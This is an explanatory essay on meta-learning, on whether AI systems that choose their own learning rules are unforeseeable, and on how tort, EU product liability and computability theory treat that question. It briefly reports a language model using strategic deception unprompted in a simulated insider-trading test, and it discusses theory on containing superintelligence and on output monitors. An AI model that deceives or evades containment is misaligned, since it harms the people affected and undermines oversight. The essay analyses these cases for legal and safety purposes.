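# Can AI Systems Design Their Own Learning Algorithms, and Would That Make Their Actions Unforeseeable?

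## What does it mean for an AI system to design its own learning algorithm?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns the examples into rules. People have mostly written learning algorithms by hand, but researchers also build software that searches for better ones, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Some writers on law and ethics hold that a machine that chose its own learning algorithm would be impossible to predict. The meaning of that claim depends on how much of the learning process the machine chooses, since people may control some parts and hand over others.

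### A spam filter with two weights

A very small spam filter is enough to show the parts. Suppose it looks at two features of an email: x₁, the number of words from a list of typical sales words, and x₂, the number of links. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A fixed function, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the email is spam. This formula is the model. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through one training step for a model of this kind. Its example classifies film reviews, but the same numbers can be used for emails.

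The weights and the bias all start at zero. The first training email contains three sales words and two links, and a person has labelled it as spam. The filter computes z = 0 and σ(0) = 0.5, but the right answer is 1. Jurafsky and Martin measure how wrong this is with the cross-entropy loss, which for a spam email is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to "spam". Here it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error multiplied by the feature, so the slopes are (0.5 − 1) × 3 = −1.5 for w₁, −1.0 for w₂ and −0.5 for b. A negative slope means that raising the number lowers the loss, so the learning algorithm, gradient descent, subtracts the slope times a step size from each number. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are w₁ = 0.15, w₂ = 0.10 and b = 0.05. Given the same email again, the filter computes z = 0.70 and a spam probability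 of 67 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.40.

Training repeats this step over thousands of labelled emails, which are the data. The instruction "subtract the step size times the slope" is the update rule, and the loss is the objective, the quantity that training pushes down. The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training starts. It matters more than its humble name suggests. With a step size of 1 in place of 0.1, that single email would have driven its own score to 99.9 per cent, and an innocent message with one sales word and one link would then score 95 per cent, against 57 per cent with the smaller step. (Kim, Alber and colleagues, in *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law*, count a network's structure and its loss function among the hyperparameters too. The narrower use keeps these choices apart.)

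The remaining part is the evaluation procedure, the test and score someone uses to compare finished filters and choose one. The test has to be run on emails that were not used in training. Domingos explains in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that a program can do well on its training examples by memorising them, and may then do no better than random guessing on new ones.

The two-weight filter changed its rule for sorting mail with the first email, but its learning algorithm stayed the same. It already fits a common description of learning machines. Zech (2020), in *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, a survey of digital technology for lawyers, quotes the German legal writer Cornelius as saying that intelligent systems can change the algorithms underlying their behaviour and so determine their own path to the goal. Kim and colleagues make the general point that programmers write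 learning algorithms out explicitly, step by step, and leave only the output open. A machine that designs its own learning algorithm would have to do more than the filter does.

### A ladder of choices

Kim and colleagues treat a machine's decision as selecting the most suitable option from a set of possibilities, under given instructions. Choosing in this sense need not imply free will. A machine could choose more and more of the filter, and each row of the table below includes the choices in the rows above it.

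| What the machine chooses | In the spam filter | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 | The formula, step size, update rule, objective and test |
| Hyperparameters | A step size of 0.1 or of 1 | The range of settings to try, the formula, update rule, objective and test |
| Architecture | One weighted sum, or a network of many | The building blocks, update rule, objective and test |
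| Update rule | Subtract step size times slope, or do something else | The operations from which a rule may be built, the objective and the test |
| Objective | Count all errors alike, or count a lost invoice ten times | The test that decides which objective trains the best filter |
| Evaluation procedure | Which emails form the test, and what score is good enough | The starting program, its access to data and equipment, and the decision to use the result |

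A filter's architecture determines what it can learn. Domingos calls the set of classifiers that a learner can represent its hypothesis space, and the learner cannot learn a classifier outside that space, however much data it gets. For example, a network with an extra layer can represent a pattern in which sales words alone suggest spam, links alone suggest spam, and the two together mark a newsletter that the user wants, but a single weighted sum cannot.

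A machine first designs a learning algorithm in the full sense when it designs the update rule. One possible rule ignores the size of the slope and moves every number by 0.1 in the downhill direction. After the first email, all three numbers would be 0.10, and the email would score 65 per cent instead of 67. To find out which rule is better, an outer process could train one filter under each of a hundred candidate rules, score the filters on fresh emails and keep the rule that produced the best one. This is the two-level structure of meta-learning. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks (2020)*, a survey, sorts the field by three questions: what the outer process learns, which may be anything from a model's starting weights to readable program code; how it searches, whether by gradient descent, by trial and reward or by simulated evolution; and what goal the search serves, called the meta-objective.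 That goal and the tasks used to train the outer process are also design choices.

When a machine learns its own training objective, that objective still serves an outer goal that the machine does not set. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis on machine-made objectives, uses the same scheme and keeps a meta-objective above the parts that the machine learns. Domingos notes that in handmade systems, too, the function a learner optimises internally may differ from the one people care about, partly because the internal one is easier to optimise. A machine that finds a better stand-in for the outer goal improves the training without changing that goal.

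If a process can choose its own evaluation procedure and selects tests for the scores they yield, it will choose easy ones, such as ten emails that the filter already sorts correctly. Choosing between tests therefore requires another standard, which comes either from a person or from the program that the process began with. People wrote that initial program, but what the system now counts as success may be far removed from what they wrote. Zech holds that systems which set their own goals are subject to less control, and adds that developers already find it hard to specify goals properly when they choose the goals themselves.

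### Two readings of "evaluation algorithm"

Much therefore depends on what "evaluation algorithm" means. It can mean the method by which a system analyses incoming data, such as the formula that turns an email into a spam score, or the standard by which someone judges the results, such as the share of errors on a held-out set of emails. Zech's outline of a data-analysis project includes both at different stages. The analyst prepares the data, selects suitable algorithms, tunes their parameters, and finally evaluates the resulting models and keeps the best. The German word *Auswertung* usually means the analysis of data but is often translated as "evaluation", which can confuse English readers of German legal writing. Domingos adds to the confusion by using "evaluation" for the objective used in training, which belongs with the second meaning.

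On the first reading, a machine that chooses its own evaluation algorithm has chosen a model or a way to produce one. People may not understand the method, but they can still check its outputs against labels they trust. On the second reading, they lose that check unless they keep a test of their own. Switching between the two readings without acknowledging it makes a change of method look like a loss of all standards.

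### Four things one might foresee

"Unpredictable" can also mean several things. The most demanding kind of prediction is of a system's exact action, such as whether a filter will block the email that arrives at nine tomorrow. Anyone with the filter's weights and the email could compute the answer, but nobody has the email yet, and before training nobody has the weights either. Domingos counts 2^100,000 possible inputs for a dictionary of 100,000 words, each present or absent, which is too many to check in advance. Zech calls this limited foreseeability the central problem of learning systems, and agrees with the jurist Schirmer that no one can say with certainty beforehand how such a system will decide a particular case.

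Kim and colleagues object that machine-learning output is predictable because designers know the task and the procedure in advance, though not the exact values. They add that a person could in principle do the same calculations by hand, though it would take prohibitively long. This shows that the procedure determines the result, but it does little to help someone who must decide today whether to rely on the filter and can learn the result only by running it.

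The frequency of errors is easier to foresee. Domingos gives the basic argument. If a filter's true error rate is greater than ε, the chance that it sorts n random, independent emails without a mistake is less than (1 − ε)^n. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 emails, that is about 1 in 23,000. The calculation does not depend on how the filter was made, so it applies whether a person or a machine designed the learning algorithm. But if a search produces a thousand filters with error rates above 1 per cent, the upper bound on the chance that at least one passes rises to about 4 per cent. The calculation also assumes that future mail resembles the test mail, which spammers have a strong incentive to prevent. This sort of knowledge may be enough for legal purposes, since Zech observes that the law accepts probabilities if they are high enough.

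We can also foresee limits on the filter's behaviour. Its score lies between 0 and 1 whatever the weights. If the mail program has no command for deleting messages, training cannot make the filter delete one. If the program delivers everything from the user's address book before the filter runs, the filter cannot affect those messages. These limits hold under any learning algorithm, as long as the learning process cannot rewrite the code that enforces them. Zech says programmers can still limit what a system can learn, but warns that provable guarantees are difficult to obtain. Cutting a system off from networks and the physical world also limits what it can do, but makes it much less useful.

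Finally, one can try to foresee the kind of harm a system will cause. For example, one can foresee that a spam filter will lose some invoices without knowing which ones. This is usually the level that matters in tort, the law of civil wrongs. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes legal writer Curtis Karnow's worry that neither the actions nor the potential harms of truly autonomous robots are foreseeable in the sense the law requires. It also reports that other commentators concede that interactions within a system may produce "genuinely unforeseeable categories of harm". Evidence that a system's next action is uncertain does not establish this much stronger claim. Foreseeability may also differ from person to person. Zech distinguishes the programmer, the trainer and the user, who have different degrees of influence over what a system learns and so different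 chances of foreseeing what it will do.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

All four kinds of foresight depend on whether learning has stopped. A manufacturer can train a system, end the learning and sell identical copies. Zech calls this freezing and regards it as a way to gain control. Once frozen, the two-weight filter will give the same email the same score next year, and a test of one copy holds for all of them.

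Suppose instead that the filter keeps learning from its user, with the step size still at 0.1, and that the mail program blocks any message scoring above 60 per cent. The user receives the message with one sales word and one link, which scores 57 per cent, and marks it as legitimate. One more gradient step lowers the weights to about 0.093 and 0.043 and the bias to −0.007. The original spam email's score falls from 67 per cent to 59, so it now gets through. People wrote every line of this learning algorithm, but they could not have predicted this outcome without knowing what the user would click.

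Who designed the learning algorithm and when the learning stops are separate matters. A machine might invent an update rule in the laboratory and use it to train a filter whose weights are then fixed, so that people can test it like any other product. A rule written by a person might keep running for years on customers' computers, until each copy of the filter behaves differently. The hardest case is a system that both designs its own update rule and keeps revising it while in use, because a test before release covers neither the later weights nor the later rule for changing them. Explaining an error afterwards is also harder, because an investigator would need a record of the data the system learned from. Zech points out that for machines that learn from sensors, such records may exceed the available storage.

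## Why would choosing its own learning algorithm make an AI's actions unforeseeable?

The worry about machines that choose how to learn grew out of an older worry about machines that learn at all. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and users of learning machines could no longer predict what the machines would do, and so could not justly be held responsible for the results. Legal writers then applied this argument to liability law, where a defendant is often not liable if nobody could have foreseen the harm. A machine that designs its own learning algorithm looks like the extreme case, but whether it is depends on what people were basing their predictions on.

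### How programmers lose control, step by step

Matthias starts from the condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual that describes what it will do in normal use, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour after delivery.

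One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer replies that the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias accepts this reply, while allowing that the manufacturer might be able to prove mathematically that the system will eventually minimise total waiting time. In another example, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over these actions to be responsible for them, and calls this the responsibility gap.

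Matthias then orders programming techniques by how much control the programmer keeps. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction. With an expert system built from logical rules, she no longer controls the order in which the program draws its conclusions, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which she can only probe with tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, often continues while the system is in use, so even her test results may be out of date. She has the least control with genetic programming, which breeds programs by repeated variation and selection. Matthias writes that the designer in this case creates "a machine that programs itself".

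Genetic programming comes close to a machine that designs its own learning algorithm, but people still write the procedure of variation and selection that does the learning. In Matthias's account, it produces the program that acts, such as one that steers a robot. Matthias also understates how much control people keep. Kim and colleagues list what a person must supply before a run can start: the inputs and elementary functions that programs may be built from, the measure of fitness, the settings of the run and the rule for stopping it. They mention a NASA antenna, evolved by a related method, whose "unusual organic-looking structure" expert designers would probably not have produced. The engineers knew the process would produce an antenna, though they could not have drawn its shape in advance.

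Matthias's treatment of statistics is even more doubtful. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that one can predict these machines statistically, but dismisses this as useless for questions of responsibility because, even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, a particular lift may still make an error. This is true, but it is also true of car brakes. A brake manufacturer knows roughly how many brakes will fail but not which ones, and nobody concludes that the manufacturer is therefore not responsible for the failures.

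### What happens after release

Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, instead attributes the difficulty to what a learning system experiences after it leaves its designers. Its behaviour depends partly on these experiences, and even the most careful designers cannot know what they will be. Scherer feared that a court might treat them as a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves earlier actors of liability, which might leave the victim with nobody to sue. But Scherer also pointed out that the designers of a learning system want it to behave in ways they have not foreseen, even if they did not want the particular act that caused the harm.

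Curtis Karnow doubts that robots' actions are foreseeable for a similar reason. A complicated robot interacts with a complicated environment in a non-linear way, so the effects need not be proportional to the causes. Karnow therefore doubts that either negligence or the existing forms of strict liability can deal with truly autonomous robots. Zech, who shares the concern about foreseeability, has proposed liability insurance designed for AI, which would pay victims without anyone having to settle who should have foreseen the accident.

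The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) attributes unpredictability to the internal complexity of the systems, the impossibility of testing every input, and the possibility that a machine will pursue its assigned objective in a way that makes sense for that objective but surprises people. In a Google project, a navigation system seemed to keep steering a balloon off course on a flight from Puerto Rico to Peru. The researchers suspected a fault, then found that the system had learned to tack, as sailing boats do. In another example, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path in 2018, on a route that the developer's vehicles had completed 50,000 times. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and recognised a moving bicycle only about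 a second before the collision.

In both cases, the developers set up the learning algorithm themselves and still did not foresee the result. This suggests that knowing the algorithm helps people predict a system's actions less than one might suppose, so they would lose less if a machine chose an algorithm they didn't know.

### The argument in its strong form

Several legal writers come close to saying that a machine that chooses how to learn is unpredictable. Kim and colleagues quote Ugo Pagallo and co-authors, who describe AI as "capable of defining or modifying decision-making rules autonomously", and Ryan Abbott, who writes that AI systems can determine their own means of reaching their goals. Cornelius, in the passage that Zech quotes, says that AI systems change the algorithms that underlie their behaviour. The British Columbia Law Institute, in its chapter on the sources of unpredictability,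 discusses only rules that a system infers from data. None of these writers gives the complete argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Nobody can list a learning system's actions in advance, because the actions depend on experience that the system has not yet had.
2. People who know its learning algorithm can still anticipate the system, because they know how any given experience would change it.
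3. A system that chooses its own learning algorithm deprives people of that knowledge.
4. People have nothing else from which to predict.
5. Therefore nobody can foresee what such a system will do.

The first premise is sound if "actions" means exact actions. The second is only partly true. DeepMind's engineers knew how their Go program AlphaGo had learned, but according to the British Columbia Law Institute, they at first thought its 37th move in the second game against the world's leading player was a mistake. They could still predict that AlphaGo would play to win. That prediction came from the program's objective, so it would have held even with a different learning algorithm, as long as the objective stayed the same.

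How far the third premise holds depends on when the machine chooses its update rule and who can inspect it. If the machine picks a new rule in the laboratory, its makers can read and study it as they would a colleague's. But if it picks a new rule every night at a customer's site, they may know only the search space and the score used to compare candidates.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can still predict a system's behavior from its objective and, as with the spam filter, from tests of its output and limits that the learning process cannot change. Of the four things one might foresee, listed in the previous section, the argument casts doubt only on the exact action, which is already unforeseeable for every learning system under premise 1. Choosing the algorithm still matters in practice, because the same experience can then change the system in more ways. That makes prediction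 harder, but it does not support the conclusion that prediction becomes impossible.

### The technical reply

Kim and colleagues dispute an earlier step in the argument, its description of the machine. They distinguish autonomy, which means self-government and includes the ability to disobey, from automation, which means that a task runs without direct human intervention. They consider machine learning automation, because a program cannot break the constraints its programmers impose. Even the random numbers used in training usually come from a formula and a starting value that someone supplied. They add that, with a good training setup, neural networks that start from different random weights turn out quite similar, although genetic programming is more sensitive to chance. If a system in contact with the real world gets out of its designer's control, they attribute this to the world's unpredictability.

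The lead author applies the same reasoning to accidents in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023), which considers a self-driving car that leaves the road. The car did so because of its current input and its parameters, which resulted from the model, the training data and the learning algorithm. Each of those three traces back to people, so human control still exists but is dispersed among many people, which makes it hard to say whose conduct led to the harm. Kim would therefore describe the harm as mediated by AI rather than caused by it. A self-chosen learning algorithm adds one more link to this chain. The parameters came from an update rule, the rule came from a search, and people wrote the search and the score that guided it.

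This is a good answer to the claim that no human is behind the harm, but a much poorer answer to the complaint about prediction, since even a deterministic procedure, like the spam filter's, produces no result until the data arrive. Attributing the uncertainty to the environment doesn't help either, because whoever releases the machine has to anticipate both the environment and the machine's response to it. Kim accepts "to some extent" that machine-learning systems can have implications beyond their developers' intentions. The European Commission, in an assessment that Kim quotes, worried specifically about systems that keep learning after release and "may even change their own behaviour in unforeseen ways".

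Kızılırmak (2025) takes the middle position that people can anticipate roughly what a system will do even when they cannot anticipate its exact outputs. This fits the balloon and AlphaGo cases better than either extreme does, and it is close to a distinction that courts have long drawn.

### What a negligence court asks

Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the most capable AI systems face little advance regulation, so for now the common law of torts will largely have to govern their development. Tort law's main instrument is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts in negligence cases consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach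 was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one close enough to justify liability.

At the stage of breach, most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. In an example Abungu takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. At the stage of proximate cause, courts usually ask whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". British courts can also be generous to claimants at this stage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and caused an explosion that burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not.

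A defendant therefore does not win merely by proving that nobody could have predicted the machine's exact action. But the law has no rule for how broadly to describe a "kind" of harm, and Abungu expects both sides to exploit this, with claimants describing the risk in general terms ("the agent might injure someone") and defendants pointing to the peculiar chain of events. Even after a breach, a claim may fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if the harm came about in an unexpected way, or if the victim was not among the people the conduct foreseeably endangered.

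The British Columbia Law Institute is less confident in the ordinary tests. Judges ask what a reasonable person would have seen as a real risk, and they decide this from human experience of cause and effect. The Institute thinks they would seldom find a machine's surprising behaviour foreseeable on that basis. It recommends that courts treat unpredictability itself as a known risk that may lead to unknown ones. Courts would limit this by considering the system's known attributes, its intended uses, and other uses and misuses that people could have predicted. On this approach, a maker who sells a machine that rewrites its own learning algorithm could not use surprise as a defence, because the ability to rewrite it is a known attribute and a reason to take more care.

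Foreseeability also changes with what people know. The Institute repeats a 2018 hypothetical from the American writer Yavar Bathaee, in which a share-trading system learns to move prices by timing its social media posts, whether true or false. At the time, a developer might plausibly have called this kind of harm unforeseeable. Researchers have since tested a large language model in a simulated insider-trading scenario, where it used strategic deception without being instructed or trained to do so. A developer who has read about that experiment will find it harder to claim that such harm was unforeseeable.

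### Abungu's proposals for autonomous agents

Abungu focuses on the duty stage, where a judge can end the case before a jury hears it. Oregon courts effectively presume foreseeability at this stage. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty, but policy considerations can defeat it. New York courts look closely at the facts, which Abungu thinks puts claimants at a disadvantage. Suppose an AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable person would have anticipated this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win on that ground without a trial.

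The proposals cover personal injury caused by agents that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision, including fully autonomous ones that write and run their own code. Courts that already presume foreseeability would change nothing. Courts in the second group would let policy considerations defeat a duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. When deciding whether a duty exists, courts in the third group would treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by misuse of an agent, its malfunction or its misalignment (pursuing something that people did not intend). Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause, so a developer who had taken proper care could still win.

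The justification rests on what Abungu calls abstraction choices. Engineers decide what to specify themselves and what to leave to the machine, and they often accept less predictability in return for better performance. With reinforcement learning, for example, they specify the reward and leave the strategy open. Abungu considers it unfair for developers to make that trade and then rely on the unpredictability in court. Matthias took nearly the opposite view, that society cannot do without learning machines because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. Even if Matthias is right about the lifts, Abungu's argument is stronger against self-designed learning than against learning in general, because a maker who needs a learning algorithm does not usually need one that rewrites itself on the customer's premises.

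Abungu also considers an objection from the tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome and will not make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broader duty could encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. This seems right about general precautions, since an emergency stop works whether or not its designer imagined the accident. But the proposals achieve less than their name might suggest, because they bring the injured person before a jury and leave the hardest questions about care and causation to be argued there.

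### The European Union's product liability rules

Product liability is based on the condition of the product rather than the conduct of its maker. The European Union's new Directive 2024/2853 expressly includes software and covers products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

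Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This responds almost directly to the case of Matthias's lift manufacturer, although recitals are part of a directive's explanatory preamble and guide its interpretation without being rules themselves.

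Article 11 contains two defences that matter for learning products. The first, which a maker of learning machines would be likely to try, is that the defect probably did not exist when the product was released. A manufacturer cannot use this defence for a defect in software, including updates, that is within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a manufacturer that can still send new software to its machines will find it hard to argue that they are outside its control.

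The second is the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was released or while it was under the manufacturer's control. This standard is far more demanding than a reasonable person's foresight because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer knew. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions.

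The definition of a substantial modification also depends on foreseeability. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. According to the recitals, continuous learning can cause such a change, and the product then counts as newly released from the time of the change. A machine sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules if learning substantially modifies it in 2027.

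The court must presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The directive leaves fault-based claims to national law. The Commission proposed a second directive to make those claims easier where AI is involved, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

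### A delivery robot that rewrote its learning rule

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along city pavements. At every blind corner it estimates the chance of meeting a pedestrian, and it slows down if the estimate is above 1 per cent. Its original learning rule averages over all past trips. At one corner it has met someone on 50 of 1,000 trips, so the estimate is 5 per cent.

The manufacturer has also installed a program that tries other learning rules and keeps whichever gives the shortest delivery times. One night this program adopts a rule that multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 after each trip and adds 0.1 if the robot met someone. Over the next holiday, the robot passes the corner 16 times and meets nobody. The estimate falls to 5 × 0.9^16, or about 0.9 per cent, and the robot no longer slows down. Under the original rule, this would have taken 4,000 empty trips. On the first working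 day after the holiday, the robot takes the corner at full speed and breaks a woman's leg.

Nobody at the manufacturer could have predicted the new rule, or the corner and day of the collision. But someone who thought about a robot that learns when to slow down could foresee that it might learn to slow down too rarely and hit people as a result. The likely direction of the error was also foreseeable, because the score used to select learning rules rewarded speed.

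In a negligence claim against the manufacturer, the woman should have little trouble establishing duty in a state that presumes foreseeability. In New York, the manufacturer could argue that no one had anticipated a robot replacing its own learning rule in this way, but Abungu's broad category would defeat that argument. The main dispute would be over breach. A fixed speed limit at blind corners, which the learning process could not change, would have prevented the accident and cost very little. The manufacturer could also have tested every new rule on recorded trips before the robot used it. Rachum Twaig (2020) proposes writing some such precautions into law: a duty to monitor robots, built-in emergency brakes, and continuing support and patches. A defendant who failed to provide them would be liable, while one who had provided them would face only the ordinary rules of tort. On proximate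 cause, a broken leg is the sort of injury one expects when a robot drives into someone, even if what led the robot to do so was unusual.

The manufacturer is not the only possible defendant. The British Columbia Law Institute separates "upstream" defendants, who design, train and test a system, from "downstream" ones, who use it or control its risks after release. The company that supplied the rule-searching program is upstream. It may be unfamiliar with this city, but it knows better than anyone what sort of rules its program can produce. The delivery company is downstream and may know nothing about learning rules, but if residents had complained of near misses, it could have foreseen a collision without understanding the cause, and could have taken the robots off the street. What counts as foreseeable therefore differs between the three companies. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026)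 points out that humans cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, so even the supplier would have to study which rules its program tends to select. If it never does so, it can truthfully say that it did not know, but a court can still ask what it should have known.

If the accident happens in the European Union, and the robot entered the market in 2027, the woman can sue the manufacturer without proving that it should have foreseen anything. She has to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court will consider its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer may object that the dangerous rule did not exist when the robot was sold. That objection will probably fail if the manufacturer can still update the robot's software. If it can't, the woman can reply that the robot was defective from the start because it left the factory with a program that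 could change its learning rule and without a fixed limit on its speed at corners.

The development-risk defence would depend largely on how the court described the defect. No expert could have discovered beforehand that the robot would adopt a multiplier of 0.9, but any competent engineer could have discovered that it might learn to take corners too fast. Recital 32 supports the second, broader description. The supplier of the program may also be liable as the manufacturer of a component. The delivery company is not liable under the directive merely because it used the robot. A claim against it would fall under national law and would normally require fault.

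The case would be much harder if the harm were of a different kind, for example if the robot had learned to clear its path by setting off fire alarms and the woman had fallen in a crowded stairwell during the evacuation. The manufacturer could then reasonably argue that nobody expects a parcel robot to cause injuries inside an office building, and a negligence claim might well fail on proximate cause. But the robot could set off the alarms only if someone had connected it to the alarm system, and a manufacturer can decide whether to provide that connection without predicting how the robot will learn.

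## Does theory say that such a system cannot be predicted?

The legal writers infer unpredictability from the characteristics of learning machines. Some computer scientists have tried to prove it using computability theory, the study of what a computer could work out with unlimited time and memory. The theorems they start from are correct, and better technology won't overturn them, but these theorems only rule out methods that work for every possible program. People usually want to know about one program, or a few.

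### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, one could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

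In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from whether a program stops to nearly everything that programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning its output for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide, for every mail program, whether the program never deletes a message. To find out whether some program *a* stops on input *i*, one could build a mail program that first runs *a* on *i*, without access to the mailbox, and then deletes a message. The new program deletes a message if and only if *a* stops, so the checker's result would also settle whether *a* stops. Turing proved that no program can determine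 this in every case, so no such checker can exist. A similar construction works for any other property that the theorem covers.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replace the deleted message with harm to humans. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy must decide whether any given program, with the state of the world as its input, will harm anyone. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then does something harmful. The program does harm only if the computation ends, so a general harm checker would solve the halting problem.

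They then argue that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, so questions about it are as hard to answer as questions about programs in general. This step is doubtful because it assumes that the machine would run whatever program its surroundings supplied, including one that ended in the harmful routine. A computer that can run any program need not be set up to run every program it is given.

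### Every program and this program

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the containment proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". A checker may be useful without covering every program, because it can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and its owner can refuse to run any program that gets a "don't know". Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify restricted programs this way, for example in train scheduling, but they think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They also admit that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people sensibly open apps anyway.

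One of their own examples shows how much the word "every" matters. Among Turing machines with five working states and two symbols, which are tiny programs, the one that runs longest before stopping takes 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. They took this as a sign of how hard it would be to inspect a superintelligence, which would be vastly more complicated. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. There is still no general method for such questions, but people answered this finite list by using different arguments for different machines. This doesn't always work. A program that searches for a contradiction in a set of mathematical axioms will run forever if the axioms are consistent, but if they are also strong enough to include arithmetic, nobody can prove from the axioms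 themselves that the program will never stop.

Rice's theorem also applies to a machine that chooses its own learning algorithm just as it applies to a word processor, because the search for an update rule, the rule it finds and the model that the rule trains together make up one program. If undecidability alone made self-designed learning unforeseeable, it would make all other software unforeseeable too.

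Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a narrower objection. Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, but whether a machine keeps a secret may also depend on how it computes. One program might write a secret code into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, while another gives the same answer without ever writing the code. Someone who can read the memory learns the secret only from the first program. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable remains an open question, but suspects that it isn't. This is a fair criticism of the appeal to Rice's theorem, but a general checker is probably still impossible. The main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies directly on the halting problem, and it seems to still hold if the harmful routine consists of revealing the code.

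A more practical response is to build systems whose properties are easy to prove. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that an ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications. In principle, one could therefore check a network with an L-bit input on all 2^L possible inputs. For 1,000 bits that is about 10^301 checks, so they suggest filtering the output instead. A second program, the judge, checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. They point out that the network is no longer guaranteed to finish if someone runs it in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting until it decides that it is done, but that a counter that forces the loop to end restores the guarantee. They leave open how to write a judge that detects everything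 people would object to.

### A program that rewrites itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) may give the strongest version of the undecidability argument for systems that change their own learning. In its argument, a system rewrites itself by a rule Φ, so that program x becomes program Φ(x). If the new program's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, then whether a rewrite preserves the program's safety status is also a question about behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and no method can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the next rewrite.

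Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take impossibly long, and concludes that a safety certificate can remain valid only if the system has stopped changing what it does.

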